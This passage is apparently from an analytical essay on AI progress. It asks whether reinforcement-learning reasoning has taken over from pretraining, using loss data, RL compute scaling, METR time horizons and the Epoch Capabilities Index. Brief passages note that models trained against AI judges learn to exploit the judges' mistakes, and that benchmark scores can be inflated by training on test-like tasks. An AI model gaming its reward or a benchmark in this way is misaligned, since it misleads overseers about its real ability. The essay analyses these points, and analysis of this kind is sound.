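The missing entry is a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's reasoning training, which OpenAI never released. If reasoning had made further pretraining irrelevant, this model would score about 149. If the gains from pretraining and reasoning training multiply, it would score about 159, because gains that multiply the time horizon add up on the index. If a better pretrained model also lets reasoning training achieve more, the score would be higher still. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.5 came out after many further improvements in reasoning training, so its score can't substitute for the missing one.

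The nearest substitute comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted an equation of this form:

$$\text{ECI} = a - b\,L + c\,t$$

Here $L$ is the loss of the underlying pretrained model and $t$ is the release date. The coefficient $c$, the rate at which capability rises among models with equally good pretraining, was 6.9 points a year. Overall, the best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) happened at fixed loss, and the rest went together with better pretraining. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which also makes Ord's concern about code look less serious.

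For these models, pretraining and reasoning were both still contributing in the middle of the reasoning era. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. The date term also includes everything else that improved over time, such as learning from the output of stronger models. The equation adds the two contributions. It fits well ($R^2 = 0.90$), as we would expect if pretraining and reasoning multiply, but it has no term for testing whether reasoning works better on a better base.

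Pachocki thinks the many other methods depend strongly on pretraining, and writes that they are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from it. OpenAI links its groundbreaking results in mathematics to a loss of about 0.76, overfeed.news reports. But those models also had better reasoning training than any before them, so the loss can't fully explain the results.

Some evidence counts against a tight link between loss and capability. One model in the table has lower loss than o3 but a much lower score, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. OpenAI's loss also began falling seven times faster in 2026 without a similar speed-up in the capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's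 tentative explanation for this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write more before answering. Loss also does not translate into ability at a constant rate. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for training AI models, summarises the GPT-4.5 team as saying that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

The shape of the stacked curves depends on how reasoning relates to pretraining. If reasoning had replaced pretraining, the usual drawing would be right, with one curve flattening and the next rising above it. If their gains multiply, both curves keep mattering, and companies can work on whichever is cheaper to improve at the time. Progress since 2023 looks much like this. If reasoning depends on pretraining, the lower curve determines the height of the upper one, so reasoning could delay the effects of a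 stall in pretraining but would eventually stall too.

### Was 2024 a succession?

At OpenAI, reasoning clearly became the main source of progress from late 2024 until about the end of 2025, but this is harder to say of the whole industry. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the capability trend by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, so the overall frontier sped up in 2024 mostly because OpenAI overtook everyone else. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale RL at different times, and asks why people attribute Anthropic's to the use of AI coding agents instead. If so, the switch took more than a year to spread between two companies that watch each other closely. Alexander expects the next switch to take a few months.

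The definition also requires the old paradigm to be levelling off, which fits 2024 poorly. Progress in pretraining slowed while companies put their effort elsewhere, then became faster than before. The descriptive claim can still hold if it means only that different methods drove progress at different times, but 2024 doesn't work as an example of a new method keeping a trend going after the old one was exhausted.

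Alexander's argument doesn't require pretraining to have run out. Astral Codex Ten treats reasoning as one more landmark within the LLM paradigm, so on this view companies have not yet needed a successor to LLMs. The loss figures mostly support his premise that LLMs still improve with scale, though much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms instead. But his forecast also loses its best recent precedent, because in 2024 companies moved to a method that was already working while the old one still had room to improve. He is forecasting what happens in a harder situation, when LLMs have stopped improving and the replacement is still untested.

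## How close are reinforcement learning and inference compute to their own ceiling?

Spending on reinforcement learning (RL) can grow faster than the total training budget only until it takes up a large part of that budget. Gains from RL could also level off for technical reasons, however much a company spends. Reasoning models cost more to use the longer they reason, so there is a limit to how much reasoning customers will pay for.

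### Why RL could outgrow the budget

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with about ten times as much RL compute. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year. Total training compute at the leading companies was growing only about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025.

How long RL can keep outgrowing the total depends on where it starts. If RL begins at a share $s_0$ of all training compute and multiplies by $a$ each year while the total multiplies by $b$, it reaches a share $s$ after

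$$t = \frac{\ln(s/s_0)}{\ln(a/b)} \text{ years}$$

With $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 4$, RL's share grows 250-fold a year. Suppose that RL made up 1% of training compute when o3 came out in April 2025, and that the catch-up ends when it makes up half. The share has to grow 50-fold, which takes $\ln 50 / \ln 250 = 0.71$ years, so the catch-up ends around the start of January 2026. Here is the wait in months under other assumptions:

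| RL's share in April 2025 | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 1% | 6 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

The end dates run from the summer of 2025 to October 2026. At the middle speed, a tenfold error in the starting share moves the date by only five months. That helps because companies rarely publish the share, and estimates differ even for R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI puts R1's RL at about 20% of the cost of pretraining, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%, but it had first learned from examples of reasoning that R1 wrote, so it had less left to learn through RL.

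Once RL makes up half of all training compute, its share can at most double. From then on, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If the total grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four. Epoch AI expected RL to reach this limit within about a year and thought progress in reasoning models might slow as a result.

The clearest public sign that a company had reached this point came in July 2025, when xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting it had used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it but were probably close. That fits the middle of the table. Progress need not have slowed at that moment, because Epoch AI also allowed that most of the gains so far might have come from better data and algorithms.

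### Where RL levels off

A growing budget is useful only if more RL keeps making models better. Khatri and colleagues tested this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps they tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each, and they fitted this curve to the results:

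$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R$ is the share of attempts that succeed after the model has used an amount $C$ of RL compute. It starts at $R_0$ and can't rise above the ceiling $A$. The model has made half of its total gain when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute, so if a developer increases compute exponentially, the success rate follows an ordinary S-curve over time.

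The researchers checked the formula by fitting it to the first part of a training run and predicting the rest. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, with an error of about 0.02 either way, estimated from three separate runs. This means the model would succeed on only about 61% of its attempts at problems similar to those it trained on, however long it trained.

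Other changes moved the ceiling:

- More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in tests on an earlier version of the recipe.
- When the model could write up to 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling.
- A much larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it beat the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

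Many other adjustments made performance improve faster without raising its ceiling. The gains from different adjustments also don't simply add together. For example, the arithmetic fix made little difference to the small model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place.

RL has a ceiling partly because it learns from differences between attempts. The training method compares each of the model's 16 attempts at a problem with the average of all 16, and strengthens whatever the better ones did. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. This almost never happens when the model has an even chance of solving the problem, but it happens 85% of the time when the chance is 99% or 1%. As the model improves, more of the problems in a fixed set become useless for training. Khatri and colleagues found that dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time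 raised the ceiling, and adding harder ones would presumably raise it further.

So 0.61 is the ceiling of one recipe, applied to one small model and one set of problems. Their curves are also steep. With $B$ at about 2, as in ScaleRL, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes only about nine times as much compute. A company increasing its RL compute at OpenAI's early 2025 pace would cover that range in about four months. OpenAI's training can't have followed such a steep curve, because o1's scores kept rising while its RL compute grew a thousandfold. A larger and more varied supply of problems may explain the difference. If it does, the ceiling of RL as a paradigm depends heavily on how fast companies can make good new problems, which Epoch AI had already named as a possible constraint.

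More recent work makes the ceiling look harder to measure. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute. The straight line has no ceiling, yet both fit the data almost perfectly over the range used for fitting, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. The S-curve's bend typically appears only late in training, at far more compute than most researchers can afford. The straight line must eventually fail, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but the data don't show where.

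Predictions from these curves were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more erratic for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues also mostly tested predictions over a doubling of compute, and the largest increase they report is a little under threefold. Neither study tests predictions over a tenfold increase, which companies need in order to know what their next one will bring.

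### How much of the gain comes from longer answers?

RL can improve a model's answers at a given length, and it can also teach a model to make good use of much longer ones. Ord thinks the second effect is larger. At the same answer length, reasoning training made Claude Sonnet 3.7 only a little better than the earlier model it was probably based on. But the new model could also use chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, which improved its performance much more. By Ord's rough figures, the extra training added about 1% to the cost of making the first reasoning models, while running them with full-length reasoning cost about 30 times as much per answer.

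Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also finds that OpenAI didn't need much more training compute to get from GPT-4o to o1, and attributes the improvement to a major algorithmic innovation. A company can switch from short answers to long ones only once, and after that it has to scale something to keep improving.

Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1 to estimate the gains from further scaling. On one chart, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. On the other, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that it takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. This fits fairly well with a later OpenAI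 chart, on which the score rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and o3.

If Ord is right, multiplying RL compute by some factor improves performance as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor. During the catch-up, a thousandfold yearly increase in RL compute had the same effect as using about 32 times as much inference compute per answer. Afterwards, a fourfold yearly increase has the same effect as only doubling inference compute.

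Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Other researchers' estimates suggest that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and therefore about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. Scaling up RL that much from Grok 4 would take five new data centres for every GPU that xAI used, and five years of the world's electricity. Ord calls this comparison an educated guess. It can't be more than that, because one of the two estimates behind the inference figure comes from programs that play board games. In *How well does RL scale*, the LessWrong version of the essay, Ord concludes that compute will bring less progress than people might have thought, which lengthens timelines.

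Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL's gains come largely from longer outputs, but disputes that those gains are expensive and that the returns are poor. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because its tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

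Ord estimated the returns by reading slopes from a few points on OpenAI's original chart, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis. The slope can also change with the training method. ScaleRL's was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, an older and widely used method, although at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

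The figure of 10,000 looks too precise, and the slope of the first chart implies something closer to 4,000. As a further check, Ord notes that GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores, which would fit a tenfold increase in RL. But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used for GPT-5, so this shows only that the numbers could be consistent. The general claim that RL compute gives poorer returns than inference compute is better supported, and Epoch AI accepts it for tasks that a model can already solve by thinking for longer.

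Falling inference costs help people who want today's AI abilities next year, but they help less with the hardest tasks, which need long outputs from the newest and most expensive model. Epoch AI cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that even for these tasks, the price should be compared with what a person would charge. If a task would take an engineer 12 hours at $100 an hour, a company can spend several hundred dollars on inference and still save money.

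This suggests that the ceiling on inference compute is partly economic and rises as computing gets cheaper. There is also a technical limit. Ord notes that with some models and tests, scores level off well below 80% no matter how much inference compute the model uses.

### A slowdown forecast for 2026

In early 2026, a forecaster on LessWrong used the catch-up argument to predict when progress would slow. METR's time horizons had recently been doubling about every three and a half months, and the forecaster attributed much of this speed-up to RL growing from a small base. The forecaster expected progress to slow in 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of total compute, but allowed that progress might instead speed up if AI started to accelerate AI research.

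Some signs already suggested that extra RL compute did less than people had hoped. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that a large increase in RL might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

So far the slowdown hasn't appeared. The doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 is 3.6 months, almost exactly the rate that the forecaster expected to fade. How strongly this counts against the forecast depends on when the slowdown was supposed to start:

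| Path of the time horizon in 2026 | Growth over the year |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months throughout | 10.8-fold |
| Slowing to 7 months at midyear | 5.9-fold |
| Doubling every 7 months throughout | 3.3-fold |

A doubling time fitted to several models is slow to reflect a change in the rate of progress. If METR's line covered two years, a slowdown that began at midyear would raise the average doubling time only to about 4 months, and one that began in January would raise it to about 4.5 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The November figure is therefore good evidence against a slowdown that lasted all year, but only weak evidence against one that began in the summer.

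Results from individual models can't settle the question either. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. If time horizons doubled every seven months, Opus 4.6 would have reached only 6.4 hours. But METR had few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is still consistent with the slower rate.

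The forecaster also assumed that RL caused the faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its own index to April 2024, five months before o1, and the change in METR's time horizon to October. Some of the speed-up in time horizons may come from the scale itself, because between GPT-4 and o1 the best models crossed roughly the stretch that Nguyen and Fithian identified as easy, from about 2 to 30 minutes. But Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If reasoning stopped contributing, progress might fall by more than half, about as much as the forecaster expected.

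Nobody outside the companies knows whether RL has caught up. If it hasn't, the expected slowdown may still be coming. Otherwise, something else kept progress going, and there are at least three candidates.

Anthropic's progress got faster even though RL compute for most of its 2026 Claude models can't have kept growing tenfold every few months. The largest training runs had already passed $10^{26}$ operations by May 2025, more than those models used. One explanation is that pretraining began to improve faster again in 2026. Another is that companies made better use of the same compute.

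The third is that AI is now doing much of the research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on its own capability index have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thinks that overall progress roughly doubled in speed, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the increase.

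Outsiders can't easily check this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts the finding and estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from RL making progress easier, rather than from more research effort. If RL contributed a large share, it may still be some way from levelling off.

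The forecast for 2026 therefore looks wrong so far, and the part about 2027 is still open. But the idea behind the forecast could still be right, because the period of cheap RL growth could have ended as expected while faster research hid the effect. To find out, we would need to know how much compute the leading companies use for RL, and the most recent such figure for a frontier model is the chart for Grok 4.

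### Tasks that a computer can't check

RL could have a high ceiling on tasks that a computer can check and a low one on work such as planning research, where success is harder to score. METR's results fit this so far. In one test for the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the spring, finds that AI agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks where progress was easy to verify. In one benchmark, the task is to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating what an opponent would do.

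These tasks may be beyond the reach of RL, or they may just be further behind. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other domains, with time horizons that start at different levels, which suggests a lag. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their whole work than when automatic tests score it. The score of zero on designing evaluations could mean either, since it comes from a single round. A few useful designs in the next round would make a lag look more likely.

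Another AI model could do the scoring, and Khatri and colleagues suggest studying RL with such judges. But a model learns to produce whatever its judge rewards, including work the judge rewards by mistake. If AI models are worse than people at telling good philosophical arguments from bad ones, training on their scores would not reliably produce better arguments. Human experts could score the work instead, but they are slow and expensive.

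METR's time horizon would be a poor warning of this kind of ceiling, because until November it relied on tasks that a computer could score. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons are far shorter for real work inside OpenAI and Google. A ceiling on judgement would also matter for the succession of paradigms, because choosing which new method to pursue is a task with slow and uncertain feedback. AI can still speed up the search by running the experiments that people choose, and METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic. But if AI doesn't get better at choosing, the search will depend more and more on the judgement of a limited number of people.

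## Is the same thing being measured throughout?

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are the main evidence that progress continued when developers added reasoning training to pretraining. Over the same years, METR and Epoch AI kept adding harder tests because the old ones had become too easy for new models. A bend in either trend could therefore be due to a change in the models or in the tests.

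### Benchmarks have their own S-curves

Suppose capability rises by one unit a year, and each year's best model takes the same benchmark. If the benchmark follows the ECI's formula with a slope of 1, the yearly scores might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. These scores form an S-curve even though the models improved at a constant pace, and they level off only because the test has a maximum score.

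A chart of many benchmarks, each flattening as a harder one takes off, looks like a stack of S-curves even if one paradigm drove steady progress the whole time. Such a chart is therefore not evidence that new paradigms took over from old ones. To find out whether the models' progress slowed down or sped up, researchers first have to put the benchmarks on a common scale.

### Joining benchmarks in the ECI

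The ECI does this using models tested on more than one benchmark. In a simplified example, models A, B and C come out a year apart, and an old benchmark places them at capabilities of −1, 0 and 1. On a new, harder test with 100 questions, C gets 12 right, and the next two yearly models, D and E, get 27 and 50.

To turn those scores into capabilities we need the new test's slope, which has to come from B and C, the two models that took both tests. They are one unit apart, so the slope is

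$$\alpha = \ln\frac{0.12}{0.88} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}$$

where $p_B$ is B's score on the new test. Everything after the join depends on it:

| B's score on the new test | Slope | Capability of D | Capability of E | Progress per year after the join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 8% | 0.45 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 2.2 |

With the middle score, the trend is straight. With the other two, the rate of progress halves or doubles at the join, even though the scores for C, D and E don't change from row to row. The examiners could cause either bend by replacing three easy questions with three that are just as easy for C, D and E but harder for B.

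The real index is more robust because it uses many models and tests at once, but the original scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores tend to be the ones needed to link old benchmarks to new ones, since few people pay to run an obsolete model on a new test that it will almost certainly fail.

The index also gives each model a single capability number, which works well as long as all skills improve together. Suppose that skill at checkable tasks and skill at judgment each rise by 5 points a year until reinforcement learning (RL) arrives, and then by 15 and 3 points respectively. An index with 80% checkable tests would speed up from 5 points a year to 12.6, while one with 20% would speed up only to 5.4, and hardly anyone looking at it would notice the new paradigm.

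This concern applies to the speed-up of 2024. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL works best. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, a setup that recent RL has not focused on. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

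### METR's task suites

Forecasters rely heavily on METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. METR uses human time to put every task on the same scale, so it doesn't need overlapping models in the way the ECI does. This approach requires a human hour to mean the same thing on old and new tasks.

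Kwa and colleagues' first suite already combined two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new, shorter tasks, so GPT-2's horizon and o3's depend mostly on different tasks. The suite also had few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, counts only six tasks between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and suggests that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests.

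In January 2026 METR moved to version 1.1, which kept 155 of the 170 tasks and added 73. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the number of tasks taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most stayed within the old error margins. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because two versions with so many tasks in common are not independent replications, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out. Because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, the long-run trend begins on the old version and ends on the new one. Rerunning them would have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools.

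The same update gave much shorter doubling times for recent models than for the whole period since 2019. The new tasks may have contributed to this difference. Suppose the true doubling time is seven months, but METR's human times for the longer tasks are twice as long as they should be. This adds one false doubling when models reach those tasks. Over seven years, there would be 13 doublings instead of 12, and the measured doubling time would fall only to 6.5 months. Over two years, it would fall to 5.4 months, so this kind of error distorts short recent trends much more than long ones.

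For errors in the human times alone to reduce the measured doubling time from 7 months to the latest 3.6 within two years, the times for long tasks would have to be about nine times too high relative to those for shorter ones. An error that large is unlikely, so the speed-up on METR's kind of task is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

METR (2026) called version 1.1 nearly saturated in its progress report for February. By Cotra's count, it had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left only five that could distinguish it from a better model. In November, METR introduced version 2, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

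In March, Cotra guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026 on the sort of software tasks in the old suite. A horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, on more open-ended tasks would not contradict that guess, since a model may well have a shorter horizon on such tasks. To separate the effect of the tasks from the progress of the models, METR would need several models that score well above 0% and well below 100% on both versions of the suite. The old version had few hard tasks left, so its estimates were least precise at the horizons where the new version takes over.

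Cotra also doubts that the scale makes sense for very long tasks. A test with 100 simple sums takes a child a long time, but it consists of 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. Many software projects that take months may likewise consist of tasks that take a few weeks. If so, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep going on projects of almost any length, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. On the chart, this would look exactly like the effect of a powerful new paradigm. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which wouldn't rise as much for work that people can divide up.

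### Are all doublings equal?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by replacing the assumption with a flexible curve $f$:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI $j$ completes a task of human length $t$, $\alpha_j$ is its ability, and $f$ converts length into difficulty. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero. Where $f$ is nearly flat, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability makes the horizon much longer, so the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is comparatively easy.

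They fitted two versions of this idea and tested them on groups of related tasks that they had left out of the fit. Both versions predicted success better than METR's straight-line approach on all 12 accuracy measures, and the improvement was greatest for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

In one respect, though, the analysis strengthens METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores $\alpha_j$, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$). Any speed-up on METR's chart therefore also appears in the ability scores, and the flat stretch is unlikely to have caused much of it. For horizons of a few minutes, METR's numbers seem to work better as ability scores than as lengths of time.

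The human times are uncertain too. METR treats them as exact, even though it had to rely on an expert's value for 29% of the 228 tasks. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the results:

- Including it widened the error margins on horizons by 14%.
- Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

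Doubling times barely moved because an error that makes every human time too short by the same factor also makes every horizon too short by that factor. This lowers the trend line without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks, correcting for this would add one doubling to the roughly nine between those lengths. A seven-month doubling time would then become about 6.3 months. So even a fairly large bias would change the long-run trend only a little.

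Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which every unit is the same size, as every degree Celsius is. Without such a scale, we can't say whether capability is growing exponentially or levelling off. Lewis is right about capability in general, but "the time horizon doubles every four months" is still meaningful as a claim about task length, because hours have a fixed size.

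The objection is weaker against sudden changes of pace. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't produce a sharp bend on a particular date. A bend could still come from a kink in the scale at the level the best models had reached that month, but this is less likely when measures with different units bend at about the same time. The choice of units still matters for the predictive claim, because anyone who says the next paradigm will maintain the old rate has to specify what that rate measures.

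### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November tests of judgment don't yet provide a trend. Results were poor on designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show progress, but they have no unit, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

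Longer tasks wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty for this kind of work. A good research decision can take a minute or a month. A longer time horizon is weak evidence of greater ability when a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

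### Naam's comparison with real work

Technology writer Ramez Naam used data from inside two companies to check whether METR's numbers carry over to ordinary work. The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, and the Google data from the technical documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in each company's own work with the length predicted from ECI scores:

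| Prediction | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| For the same models | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| For the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times longer | 177 times longer |

Working backwards from the second row gives only about 12 and 9 minutes for the companies' own horizons. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have under METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario, and concludes that the gap is widening.

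According to Newsroom America, OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on work that employees assign than on METR's original tasks. The dispute is about what the gap means, and Naam's addendum lists three replies.

The ECI isn't the ideal measure. Naam's predictions are converted from ECI scores, and METR's own measurements suggest shorter horizons. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, as they were on METR's first suite, the 80% horizon is roughly 7 to 10 hours instead of 26.7. That is still more than 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

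Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the ratios in the second row are about four times those in the first, but it doesn't explain the ratios in the first row, which compares like with like. The claim is also hard to check because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

The third reply, that some real tasks are impossible, could explain much more of the gap. Suppose 15% of the jobs that employees give an AI are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the data don't exist. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, the AI must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On METR's success curve, squaring the odds squares the factor by which tasks have to shrink. If 80% reliability normally requires tasks five times shorter than the 50% horizon, it would now require tasks 25 times shorter.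 A 33-fold gap would shrink to about 7-fold. If 20% of jobs were impossible, even a perfect AI would have no meaningful 80% horizon, because it would succeed on 80% of jobs at any length.

A constant share of impossible jobs can't explain slower growth, however, because it shortens every horizon by the same factor. A better explanation may be that employees hand over harder work as the models improve, which would make the measured horizon grow more slowly than the models' abilities. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. Four months is also a short period for measuring growth, since even at METR's rate the horizon would only slightly more than double.

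Other figures from OpenAI look more impressive but measure something else. The September report says the company has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful runs in which OpenAI's agents worked for four to eight hours. Those hours are the agents' working time, not the time a person would have needed. An agent can therefore contribute to a project lasting several days and still have an unaided 80% horizon of minutes.

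Naam is right that METR's horizons are a poor guide to the length of job an employee can give an AI and expect to get back finished. The evidence that real-world ability grows more slowly than those horizons is much weaker, because nobody held the jobs constant.

### Which measures can show a succession?

To show that one paradigm took over from another, a measure has to keep the same scale through the change and respond to both paradigms. Pretraining loss on a fixed text keeps its scale well and can show whether pretraining is levelling off, but it doesn't respond to both paradigms. OpenAI's loss hardly changed when the company introduced reasoning models.

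The time horizon and the ECI both respond to progress from each paradigm. Both have weak joins, but the two measures work differently, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a good fit on either alone. Together they can support claims about large changes in the pace of software progress, and the ECI can support similar claims about mathematics, provided the change lasts long enough to outweigh errors at the joins. They are less useful for deciding whether the doubling time is 3.6 months or 5 months.

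For research planning and other work that depends on judgment, no measure yet has a long enough record to show one paradigm taking over from another. Company data could help if OpenAI or Google set aside a sample of real jobs, including those that people failed to complete, and tested every new model on it. Such a test would also reveal a new paradigm that mainly improved judgment, which METR's older suites and most of the ECI's benchmarks could easily miss.

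## Can curve fitting tell a continuing exponential from a plateau?

METR's time horizons for models released up to November 2025 lie close to an exponential, but Ge and colleagues showed in February 2026 that they also lie close to an S-curve already past its inflection point. That S-curve implied a ceiling of three to four hours, which new models soon far exceeded. METR's original exponential also made poor predictions, because growth sped up.

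### Opposite conclusions from the same 15 models

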